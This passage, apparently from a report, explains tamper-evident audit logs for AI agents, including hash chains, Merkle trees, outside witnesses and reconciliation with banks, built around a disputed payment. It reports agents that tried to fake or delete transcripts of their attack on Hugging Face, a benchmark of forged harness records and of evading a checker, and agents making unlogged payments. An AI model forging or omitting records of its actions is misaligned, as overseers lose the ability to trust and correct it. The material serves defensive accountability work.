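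The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft on AI documentation in July 2026. It covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems for later, so it has no set place to describe an approval step like Okafor's "confirm" button. Zhao has asked the institute to have developers document what determines whether a model's proposed action takes effect. For the IETF draft, Zhao proposes tying each approval to the exact details it covers, such as the account number for a payment, and including those details in the minimum record.

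## How a tamper-evident log works

The entry for the €48,000 payment contains the words "account not shown". After the fraud, those words are evidence against the firm, which runs the database that stores them. If someone at the firm replaces them with an account number, the log will falsely show that Okafor approved that account. A tamper-evident log cannot stop this edit, but it lets an outsider detect it.

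AI agents can also forge records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators documented the agents' attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of what they had done (Brömme, 2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*). A log that an agent can reach needs protection from the agent as well as from the firm.

### From a hash to a chain

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common choice in these systems, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who kept the old hash can tell whether the data have changed.

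Comparing hashes works only if everyone writes the data the same way. "48000" and "48,000.00" are the same amount but have different hashes, and reordering an entry's fields also changes its hash. Brömme therefore has the software convert every entry to one standard form before hashing it.

Storing a hash next to each entry would achieve little, because a forger could edit the entry and replace its hash. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before it:

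`h(i) = H(h(i−1), i, entry i)`

H is the hash function, i is the entry's number, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Kodathala's gateway builds its audit log this way. Here are four entries from the payment, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11:40:02, agent proposes €48,000 to account ending 4471 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:41:36, Okafor's account confirms €48,000; account not shown | 7c1e | a93f |
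| 3 | 11:41:38, harness sends the payment to the bank | a93f | 05d8 |
| 4 | 11:41:40, payment tool reports success | 05d8 | e2b6 |

To check the log, a program recomputes each entry's hash from the entry, its number, and the stored hash of the entry before it, then compares the result with the entry's stored hash. If someone changes entry 2 to "account ending 4471 shown", the outcome of the check depends on how much else they rewrite.

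| What the forger rewrites | Check of entry 2 | Check of entry 3 | Check of entry 4 | Last hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text of entry 2 | Fails | Passes | Passes | e2b6 |
| Entry 2 and its hash | Passes | Fails | Passes | e2b6 |
| Also the hash of entry 3 | Passes | Passes | Fails | e2b6 |
| Also the hash of entry 4 | Passes | Passes | Passes | 31cc |

Each repair moves the failure to the next entry, until the last entry is repaired and every check passes. The only remaining trace is that the last hash has changed from e2b6 to 31cc, which only someone who knows the old hash can notice.

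*Governed MCP* (2026), a security layer for agents' tool calls, writes an entry to its hash chain in 0.73 microseconds. At that speed, a forger could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a second.

The owner can also delete entries from the end of the log. If the firm deletes entry 4, the other three still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a short test on an agent log. The check caught edits and forged signatures at the affected entry but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested edits and deletions at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the final entry. That entry may be the one in dispute if people stopped the agent as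 soon as it did harm.

An auditor who replays the chain can detect that entries are missing from the end of the log only if the auditor knows from another source how many there were. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) therefore claims too much when it says that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log.

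### Signatures and the four levels of integrity

A digital signature makes the chain harder to rebuild. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), the tool-call firewall Aegis chains its log entries and signs each one with a key that belongs to the agent concerned. A database administrator who can edit the log but does not have the private key cannot finish a forged chain, because the new entries would lack valid signatures.

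A firm that controls the signing key can change an entry and sign the new version. Signatures also do not show whether entries have been deleted from the end of the log, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid.

It therefore matters who holds the key. If Okafor's phone held a private key and signed each approval, the firm could delete the approval but could not produce one that listed the account. In Kodathala's system, the user's software uses a secret key to compute a code for each message and attaches the code to it. The gateway needs the same key to check the code, so it could also generate valid codes itself. Kodathala accepts that this gives an outsider weaker proof of who sent a message than a signature would.

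*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a design for groups of robots and software agents. Every participant, including human supervisors, signs its own messages. Each message also lists the hashes of the messages it acts on, so deleting one of those leaves a hash with no matching message. The design's guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of agent logs on four levels.

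- Level 0: nothing protects the entries, and anyone with access can change them unnoticed.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: someone signs the entries, singly or in batches, so that a third party can check them without relying on the original system.

Nian and colleagues place Aegis at level 3. The firm's log would reach the same level if the firm signed it with its own key, even though the firm could still rewrite all of it. The scale works well for judging a log's protection against an intruder who lacks the key. But in a dispute between Okafor and the firm, it matters whether only the firm vouches for the log or somebody else also holds its hashes, and the scale does not distinguish the two.

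### Checkpoints held by an outsider

A checkpoint for the four entries could read "4 entries, last hash e2b6". The firm sends it to someone it does not control, such as its insurer or external auditor. If the firm rebuilds the chain, the last hash becomes 31cc and no longer matches the checkpoint. If it drops entry 4, both the count and the hash differ from the checkpoint.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and signatures | Chain, signatures and outside checkpoint |
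|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry and leaves the hashes | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone without the key rebuilds the chain | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The owner rebuilds the chain and signs it again | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| The owner cuts off the end | Missed | Missed | Exposed |
| The owner shows two readers different logs | Missed | Missed | Exposed only if someone compares checkpoints |

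The last column holds only for entries written before the latest checkpoint. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate how long entries are exposed by multiplying the number of entries per checkpoint by the interval between entries. At one entry per second, a forger has at most 100 seconds if there is a checkpoint every 100 entries, and nearly 17 minutes if there is one every 1,000. If the firm sent its checkpoint at midnight, it would have had twelve hours to rewrite Okafor's confirmation. It had no reason to do so until it discovered the fraud, but an employee who had changed the supplier's account that morning would have had a reason immediately.

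An operator can also delay a checkpoint until it has altered the log. The recipient should therefore expect checkpoints at fixed times and treat a missing one as a warning.

If the firm loses the whole log, the insurer can use its checkpoint to prove that a log with a last hash of e2b6 existed, but not what was in it. Someone outside the firm therefore also needs a copy of the entries, or at least of the ones that concern them.

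### Merkle trees and short proofs

Suppose Okafor kept a copy of entry 2 and wants to prove that it belongs to the log behind the checkpoint. With a chain, Okafor needs the hash of entry 1 and the full contents of every entry after entry 2. If 1,048,576 entries follow, and each takes up the 512 bytes that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their system, that is about 537 megabytes, most of it about other people's payments.

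A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing entries in pairs.

1. The software hashes each of the four entries separately, which gives A, B, C and D.
2. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD.
3. It hashes AB and CD together to get a single hash, the root, which serves as the checkpoint.

To show that entry 2 is in the log, Okafor needs only the entry, A and CD. The checker hashes the entry to get B, combines B with A to get AB, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the insurer's copy of the root. This is called an inclusion proof. Okafor never sees the text of the other entries.

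Each further level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels above the entries, so the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A log twice as long needs only 32 bytes more. The firm could attach such a proof to the receipt for every approval.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the insurer holds the root for the first four entries, and the log has since grown to eight. The new root combines the hash of the first four entries with the hash of the last four. The firm sends the hash of the last four, and the insurer combines it with the root already on file. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If someone had edited entry 2, the firm could not find a hash to send that would produce the new root. For other lengths,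 the proof can contain a few more hashes, but only about one more each time the log doubles. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that packages the records of agent runs as evidence, includes consistency proofs.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine trees with a chain. They build one tree for every 100 entries and hash its root together with the result for the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a gap in the chain. In their tests, adding the trees raised detection of edits and deletions from 90 to 100 per cent. That result holds only if the forger leaves the sealed roots alone. An owner who can rebuild the chain can rebuild the trees too, so detecting that kind of forgery requires a root stored where the owner can't change it.

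### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest firm could keep two logs, one in which entry 2 records that the account was not shown and another in which it lists the account. The firm could then give Okafor's lawyer the root of one log and the auditor the root of the other, which cryptographers call equivocation. Every inclusion proof would still work against the root that each reader holds.

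Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated such a split at ten points in a log. Their system detected all ten when it had a single published root for each batch, because the second version did not match that root. It detected none without an outside anchor.

The lawyer and the auditor can catch the firm themselves by comparing roots. Signatures are most useful here, because two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the firm, prove that it kept two logs, even if neither reader knows which is genuine. But readers who don't know about each other can't compare roots.

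Independent parties called witnesses solve this problem. Each witness keeps the latest checkpoint it has signed and signs the next one only after receiving a consistency proof that links the two. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. No valid proof links the log with "account not shown" to the other version, so a witness that has signed the former will not sign the latter.

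Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers require three signatures on each checkpoint. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both, but the log can't issue a valid checkpoint while two witnesses are offline. In Du and Chen's design, the machine's vendor, the software provider, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same root. These parties have opposing interests after an accident, so they are unlikely to cover for one another.

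Witnesses see only hashes. They cannot know whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or whether the harness left something out.

### From audit logs to website certificates

These techniques are much older than AI agents. In the early 1990s, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta developed a way to timestamp digital documents so that nobody could backdate them. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design for logs on machines that an attacker might later take over. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one. An intruder finds only the current key and cannot recover the earlier ones to forge past entries. Schneier and Kelsey also noted that nobody can trust what the machine writes after the intruder has full control, and this limit still applies.

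Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 that a log built as a tree needs only short proofs, even when it is very long. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers described in 2013, uses such trees to keep public logs of the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, so a website's owner can look for certificates they never requested. The problem is harder for agent logs, because a firm can publish its certificates but not its payments.

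### Agent logging systems and what they cost

Five systems from 2026 apply these techniques to AI, and they record different things. Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, records each action from the model's proposal to the action's effects, including the policy check, the sources the agent used, the software versions, any other agent that delegated the task, and the human approval with the prompt the approver saw. For Okafor, the approval prompt is the most useful field. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

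Ojewale and colleagues record the history of the system instead of its individual actions. Their software logs the registration of datasets, training, evaluation and deployment, along with approvals and waivers that people enter by hand. This log would contain little about the transfer itself, but it could show who approved releasing a confirmation window that lacked an account number. Brömme proposes a "black box" that covers selected events. It would hash routine messages in batches and immediately anchor important ones, such as approvals and external tool calls.

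| System | What it records | Where it anchors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Every agent action, from proposal to effect | Batch roots on a public blockchain | About 48 microseconds per entry; $2.30 per 100,000 entries at assumed fees |
| aiAuthZ (Kodathala) | Every identity check and tool decision | Nowhere by default; it supplies the latest hash for the operator to store elsewhere | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, for the policy check |
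| Black box (Brömme) | Selected messages, approvals, tool calls and files | Hashes on a blockchain | No measurements |
| Audit trails (Ojewale and colleagues) | Changes to models and deployments, and who approved them | Optional in the design, absent from the prototype | No measurements |
| Aegis (Yuan and colleagues) | Tool calls, policy decisions and human reviews | No outside anchor described | Median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, for the whole check |

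The figures in the table measure different things. For Aegis, Yuan and colleagues timed the whole interception, including a request to a separate server, a scan for attacks and the policy check. Hashing and signing take far less time. *ATI* reports about 174 microseconds for all the security checks on a request with one tool call, most of it spent verifying signatures. That is about 0.02 per cent of a model call lasting one second. The test ran on one laptop, without heavy load.

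The 48 microseconds for Agent Flight Recorder include the time any log needs to write an entry. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds in the same test, so protection and richer entries together added about 27. The slowest 1 per cent of entries took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also closed a batch and signed a blockchain transaction. It could do that work in the background. Each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the plain log. Most of the data were synthetic, but in a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent, the recorder added only about 14 microseconds per event.

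Given these figures, concern about speed is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected. The greater burden is probably organisational, since somebody has to look after the keys, receive the checkpoints and notice when one fails to arrive.

### Blockchain or timestamping service

The simplest outside anchor is a timestamping authority. The firm sends it a hash, without the log itself, and the authority returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that time. RFC 3161, an internet standard, has specified the format since 2001, and *NovaFabric* uses it for agent records.

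A public blockchain also stores a hash with a time, but thousands of computers maintain it, so no single company vouches for the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this matters when two organisations have a dispute and did not agree beforehand on whom to trust, but they did not test a timestamping service or any other alternative. They accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who already share an auditor. Brömme likewise says timestamping services or public logs could replace the blockchain in the "black box".

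One advantage of a blockchain over a timestamp alone is that it exposes a firm that submits two versions of its log. A timestamping authority signs whatever hash it receives, so a firm could get valid timestamps for both versions and later produce whichever suited it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, the blockchain stores each root under the firm's address and a batch number. If the firm submits a second root for the same batch, everyone can see the conflict, and the earlier root counts.

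But the firm could submit the second version from another address, so readers need to know which address is the firm's. Bindschaedler and colleagues have each operator announce its address separately, for example in a signed document. The parties must still rely on something they settled in advance. Witnesses who refuse to sign conflicting checkpoints provide the same protection without a blockchain.

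The blockchain is also of limited use for establishing the order of events. Brömme points out that if two agents submit hashes at nearly the same time, fees and network delays can determine which arrives first, so the entries need their own sequence numbers.

At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, one anchor costs about $6.90 on Ethereum and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Anchoring a checkpoint every hour would cost roughly $60,000 a year on Ethereum and $20 on the cheaper network. However, many of the cheaper networks depend on a single operator to order their transactions, which brings back some of the reliance on one company.

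Okafor's firm already has an insurer and an external auditor. Sending both a signed, timestamped checkpoint every hour would protect Okafor about as well as a blockchain would. A blockchain makes more sense when agents from companies in different countries deal with each other only once and neither company accepts the other's auditor.

### Erasing personal data from a chained log

Privacy law sometimes gives people the right to have their data erased, but a chain is supposed to reveal any deletion. The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain.

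1. The software generates a random key for each entry and uses it to encrypt the personal details.
2. It stores the encrypted text outside the chain and puts only a hash of that text in the entry.
3. When someone has a right to erasure, the firm destroys the key, every copy of it and, ideally, the encrypted text.

Destroying the key leaves the entry unchanged, so the chain still verifies, but nobody can read the details any more. Hashing the encrypted text instead of the readable text prevents an attacker from recovering short data, such as account numbers, by hashing guesses and comparing the results. Kodathala's log and Agent Flight Recorder both keep hashes of the readable content. That is safe for long messages, but an entry is still open to guessing if the account number is its only unknown part. Mixing a random value into the data before hashing, and destroying that value along with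 the key, would also prevent the attack.

Destroying an entry's key erases its content only if nobody can recreate the key. Agent Flight Recorder derives each entry's key from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. In an audit, the firm can therefore hand over the keys to three entries out of a thousand without revealing the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an entry's key erases nothing while the batch key exists. But under their formula, anyone with the master secret can also recreate the batch key, so erasing one entry would require destroying the master secret, and with it the content of every other entry. Giving each entry its own random key avoids the problem, and a million such keys take up only 32 megabytes.

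Kodathala presents this kind of erasure as compatible with both privacy law and an unbroken audit history, but Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it satisfies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining entry reveals, since a time, a tool name and a user number can still identify someone. Other laws may require the firm to keep some records for a set period.

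For the payment, the firm could encrypt Okafor's name and leave the amount, the rule version and "account not shown" readable. If it encrypted the whole entry instead, it could destroy the key after the fraud. The evidence about the window would then be lost, but the chain would still pass every check. Kodathala's log partly guards against this by adding each erasure to the chain as a new entry. Okafor's lawyer could then see that the firm had erased the confirmation a week after the money went missing, and ask who had requested the erasure.

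## What an intact log still does not prove

Suppose the firm reforms its payments after the fraud. The agent now needs a grant from the authorisation server for any payment over €10,000, the log is a signed hash chain, and the insurer receives an hourly checkpoint. Version 3 of PAY-3 still requires a named person to approve the amount and the account. At the end of October, the log lists fourteen large payments with a grant for each, and every hash, signature and checkpoint is correct. The bank's statement lists a fifteenth, a payment of €31,000 on 20 October to a company that appears nowhere in the log.

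The log passed its checks because they test integrity (whether the recorded entries are unchanged), not completeness (whether every event has an entry). If the harness never wrote an entry for the €31,000, the checks had no alteration or deletion to detect.

### Two Octobers with the same log

Zhao proves that an auditor can never conclude from such a log alone that all the payments complied. The proof treats the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party, which writes its own log. This party may omit actions but never invents any, and it cannot alter the records of an independent writer such as the bank. An auditing method is sound if it calls a claim supported only when the claim is true, and contradicted only when it is false.

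The reasoning in Zhao's proof about Okafor's click also applies here. In one possible October, the agent makes fourteen large payments, all with grants. In another, it makes the same fourteen and a fifteenth without a grant, which its log omits. The log, including its hashes, is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict on the claim that every large payment had a grant. "Supported" would be false if there were fifteen payments, and "contradicted" would be false if there were fourteen, so a sound auditor can only answer that the claim is undecidable.

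More signatures or checkpoints would not change this, because the firm computes them from the entries it wrote. Even an honest firm whose agent made only fourteen payments cannot prove that from its log, so it needs the bank's statement as much as the auditor does.

### Why one payment can refute a claim

The claim is that every payment over €10,000 that the agent made in October met PAY-3, version 3. As with the September claim, one payment that certainly broke the rule refutes it, because nothing the auditor finds later can make that payment compliant. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor has to rule out a violation in every such payment, including any the agent did not log.

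| Verdict | What the auditor needs | What that would mean for October |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | One payment that the agent certainly made, and a complete record of grants that contains none for it | The bank confirms that the agent sent the €31,000, and the server's complete log has no grant for it |
| Supported | An independent record that would show every large payment, and a matching grant for each | The bank's statement lists fourteen payments, all of which match |
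| Undecidable | Any other combination | The bank shows the €31,000 but not who sent it |

The claim cannot currently be settled, because the €31,000 payment has several possible explanations. The agent may have paid by a route that the harness does not log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have used the same bank login. Zhao's hypothetical email case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails and a signed agent log lists three, has the same problem. If the agent had its own bank login, the bank could identify who paid.

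### What readers notice in a record

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell that something is missing from a log. Dai and colleagues built a benchmark called Hearsay to measure how much a reader can learn from a record that only the harness wrote. They audited sixteen frameworks in which the harness is the only writer. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three keep a log to which the software only adds entries. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other verdicts, but not these.

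The benchmark ran five coding harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 drove 84 on three of the harnesses. Three models and a panel of volunteers then read the records, along with the failing test from before the run and the code changes from after it, which the harness had not written.

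To test whether readers notice alterations, the researchers made one change to each of 115 records. They removed a message, changed a detail (such as turning a failed test into a passed one) or added something that never happened.

| Reader | Named the fault the agent was fixing | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
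| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful, because models given only the final code named the fault in at most 17 per cent of runs. But no reader could reliably tell an altered record from a genuine one. Gemini caught the most alterations and also rejected two in five genuine records. The researchers had revised their method of altering records until a strong model, comparing the original and the altered copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Cruder alterations would probably be easier to detect.

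The models also overrated their evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and say whether each passage was supported by anything besides the agent's own words. The share of quotations they marked as supported exceeded the share a mechanical check found by 18 percentage points for Claude, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini.

In a smaller test, closer to the missing payment, the harness left the model's reply out of 14 records. Claude called 7 of them unfaithful and DeepSeek called 8. Claude also called 5 of 13 honest records from the same tasks unfaithful, and DeepSeek 11 of 14, so neither could tell an omission from an honest record.

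### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues also gave a harness called aider a hash chain over its own record, then made it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, while a log kept outside the harness exposed the false record every time. Zhao cites these figures from an earlier version of the paper, and the revised version, which has a new title, gives the same figures. The chain worked as designed, since nobody changed an entry after aider wrote it. This was also the easiest of the tests, because it used a single harness and faults that the researchers had planted.

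Every harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so the outside log, which the paper calls a ledger, covers both. A relay between the harness and the model copies every request and reply, and another program logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything that appears only in the record was invented or rewritten.

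The software reported 109 of 115 altered records that the comparison rules had not been written for. But with the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. After they added more exceptions, it flagged one. The result on the GPT-5.5 runs is more convincing because the researchers set every rule before those records existed. The software reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those 84, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

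The researchers then gave a model the rules and asked it to get fabrications past the software. None of the text it wrote from scratch got through, but all 35 fabrications that reused a genuine sentence from the same record did. A one-line fix stopped this, but the stricter software also flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness.

A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, software was set to change any failing test result to a passing one before the model or the record received it, so the copied conversation contained the false result too. The process log kept the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. This is good evidence for watching actions as well as messages, although the benchmark covers only programming tasks of up to seven minutes and does not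 include payments.

### Banks, gateways and authorisation servers

A second writer is a party or component outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. A firm often already has several.

| Second writer | What its record can confirm | What its record cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The amount, destination and time of every payment from the account | Payments that the harness refused, or what the approver saw |
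| Authorisation server | Which grants existed, who approved them and for which details | Whether a payment followed |
| Mail gateway | The recipient of each email and a fingerprint of each attachment | Messages that went through another service |
| Model provider | The requests it received and the replies it sent | What the harness did with the replies |

Comparing the records in both directions is called reconciliation, and accountants have long done this with bank statements. Checking that every payment on the statement appears in the log tests completeness, and would turn up the €31,000. Checking that every payment in the log appears on the statement tests what auditors call occurrence, meaning whether the recorded events happened. This would expose an entry reading "payment successful" for money that never left the account.

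Matching works best if every payment has an identifier that appears in both records, because otherwise two payments of the same amount to the same supplier are easy to confuse. Zhao recommends logging an identifier for every action and reconciling routinely. If the firm had reconciled daily, it would have found the €31,000 on 21 October instead of at the end of the month, when the bank had less chance of recovering it.

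Reconciling the log with the bank's statement would have found no discrepancy in Okafor's payment, because both show that €48,000 went to the account ending 4471. Okafor's defence depends on the words "account not shown", which only the harness wrote. If the harness had falsely recorded that the window displayed the account, the bank's statement would not contradict it. Okafor would be better protected if the authorisation server displayed the details on its own screen and kept a copy, because that copy would be a record of what the approver saw, separate from the harness's.

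A second party to record events is hardest to find where one company's system hands work to another's. An opinion article in Observer describes a hypothetical patient who receives the wrong medicine after one company's agent helps with the diagnosis, another's writes the prescription and a pharmacy's dispenses it. Each company can log its own part, but none records what passed between them. The article argues that companies have little incentive to build such a record, because it would assign blame, and that their business customers will have to demand it. It offers no data, but its claim about incentives is plausible.

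### Collusion and unrecorded routes

Whether a second writer is independent depends on the dispute. The IT department that runs the authorisation server is independent of the team that runs the agent, but not in a dispute between Okafor and the firm, which employs both groups. The bank would be independent in either case.

If the two writers collude and someone at the bank removes the €31,000 from the statement, a fraudulent October would again leave the same records as an honest one. Another party, such as the bank that received the money, may still have evidence. Each additional writer means more people would have to cooperate in a deception, but does not rule one out. Whoever ran the experiment by Dai and colleagues could have rewritten its ledger, so the team compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs. Each copy matched the ledger exactly.

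An action can also bypass both records. If the agent had a login at another bank, the first bank's statement and the agent's log would agree even as money left through the second bank. The usual defence, as with grants, is to close the other routes. In the GPT-5.5 runs, each harness ran on an isolated network whose only exit was the logging relay, and no outside connection succeeded. But closing every route requires someone at the firm to know about every account, and Zhao lists actions that avoid every recorded path among the things an audit cannot rule out. A verdict of "supported" therefore depends on there being no unrecorded path.

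### Recovering authorship from the text

Sometimes the log is gone and only the finished text survives, for instance because someone pasted the agents' output into a report. The hidden patterns that Nian and colleagues describe can still help an auditor work out which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) explains how the auditor's program scores successive stretches of the text against every agent's key, marks the points where the best match changes, and assigns each segment to an agent.

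The method attributed most of the text to the right agent, and the segments it found overlapped the true ones by 81 to 84 per cent. It also scored 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1 on recovering the order of the agents' contributions.

The low score without the agents' identifiers, 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, is harder to interpret. Nian and colleagues call it non-trivial because rival methods scored at most 4.2 per cent, but a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. Since the rivals scored well below chance, the measure is probably stricter than the share of correct guesses.

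The method works only if somebody installed the keys before the agents wrote anything. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot repair an altered record or check whether an action followed a rule.

### Which step made the difference

Even a complete and accurate log only lists steps. Before the €48,000 left, the agent read the supplier file and proposed a payment, Okafor clicked, and the harness called the payment tool. The order of the entries does not show which step determined where the money went. Audita, Du and Chen's system in which participants sign their messages and cite the ones they act on, includes a method for identifying that step.

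1. The operator defines the bad outcome as something the records can confirm, such as "money reached an account that is not the supplier's".
2. The software collects every verified message that leads to that outcome through a chain of citations.
3. It discards messages whose effect never arrived, such as a duplicate order that the bank rejected.
4. It looks for minimal sets of messages that would have had to be different to prevent the outcome, and grades their authors.
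5. It reruns the incident with those messages changed, and reports them as a cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.

The grade is

`ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)`

where |X| is the number of messages that would have had to change and |W| is the number of others that the test holds fixed. If two agents each send an order that would have caused the harm alone, both orders would have had to change, so each agent gets 1/2. Okafor's case is different. Without the new bank details, the agent's proposal or the click, the money would not have reached the fraudster, so each of these gets the full grade of 1. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

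A high grade does not make Okafor culpable. Audita reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as in the law of negligence, and finds someone culpable only if their own signed conduct broke a duty on a register. Confirming without seeing the account is a breach if the register makes Okafor responsible for the account, but if Okafor is responsible only for the amount, it is a cause and not a breach. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8 per cent of cases. The calculation therefore depends on a responsibility boundary that has to be set separately.

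The guarantees assume that the software can be rerun exactly, that all influence between participants passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. A model on a provider's servers usually can't be rerun exactly, so rerunning it gives only statistical evidence. A phone call from the fraudster to the accounts department would bypass the recorded channel. In a test, Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the record, and about 16 per cent of the responsibility became invisible, but the method did not assign anyone too much blame.

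Audita was tested on language models solving school maths problems together and on simulated factory accidents modelled on 42 public reports about robots. On the maths problems, its error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In the main set of accidents, it matched every correct answer exactly. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it blamed nobody, while the language models always named someone. But the correct answers in these tests follow the same theory of causation that Audita uses, so the scores show that it applies the theory properly but not that a court would agree.

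On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time. Language models that only read the logs were right 41 to 51 per cent of the time. An organisation that has only a log therefore gains little from the method. Du and Chen have not tested it on physical robots or on systems in commercial use.

### Rerunning a single step

Even when a system can be rerun, it is easy to credit the wrong step. Mahale (2026) demonstrates this in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* with an example small enough to calculate by hand. An agent takes four steps. One retrieves a piece of information, and a later tool call acts on it, but one time in ten the call does the opposite of what the information indicates. The outcome is a number from 0 to 1 that depends half on the information and half on the tool call. The other two steps do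 not affect it.

To test a step, the software has the agent choose again at that point and measures how much the outcome changes on average. This average depends on whether the later steps use new random numbers or those from the original run. These are the results for a run whose outcome was 1.

| Step | Role | Average change if later steps choose afresh | Average change if later steps reuse the original random numbers |
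|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Retrieves the information | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Calls the tool | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the later steps make new random choices, the irrelevant step 1 appears to matter as much as the retrieval, because rerunning it also reruns the retrieval at random. Reusing the random numbers removes this error but leaves another. In the one run in ten where the tool call does the opposite of what the retrieval suggests, changing the retrieval also reverses the tool call. The changes to the two halves of the outcome cancel out and the retrieval scores exactly zero even though it mattered, so a zero score does not prove that a step had no effect.

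Mahale also compared this measure with an existing rule that picks the last step with a detectable effect. In all 60 runs, the rule picked the tool call, while the new measure picked the retrieval in 52. Both answers are defensible, because the rule finds where the outcome became inevitable and the measure finds which step made the difference. For the €48,000, one answer would be the call to the payment tool and the other the reading of the changed supplier file. The firm could choose whichever suited it unless the parties had agreed beforehand which question to ask.

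Such tests need the key that generated the random numbers, as well as the inputs and software versions in the payment entry. Recording the key is easy if the designers plan for it, but nobody can add it later. The log must also mark tools that have effects in the world, or a rerun might send the €48,000 again. In a test that Mahale cites, one prompt run 1,000 times with the randomness switched off still produced 80 different texts.

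The EU's AI Act requires none of this. Its logging duty applies to uses such as credit scoring from December 2027. The duty is meant for monitoring the system as a whole, and the Act sets no minimum content for a credit-scoring log. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether ordinary logs identify the steps that caused a decision, but published the plan without running it because no live regulated system was available. So far, only constructed examples support the method.

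The firm could give the agent the old supplier file and see whether it proposes the old account. It could also remove the click and confirm that the payment stops. But no replay can show what Okafor would have done if the window had displayed the account number.

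## How logs are used in audits, investigations and courts

Anyone who judges Okafor's payment therefore has to rely on the records people kept. In an audit, a firm usually hands over its records willingly because it wants a clean report. A regulator or an opponent in court may ask for records the firm would rather not show, and the law then determines who must produce them and what happens if they are missing.

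### Logging duties in the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act has five main rules on writing logs, keeping them and explaining decisions.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
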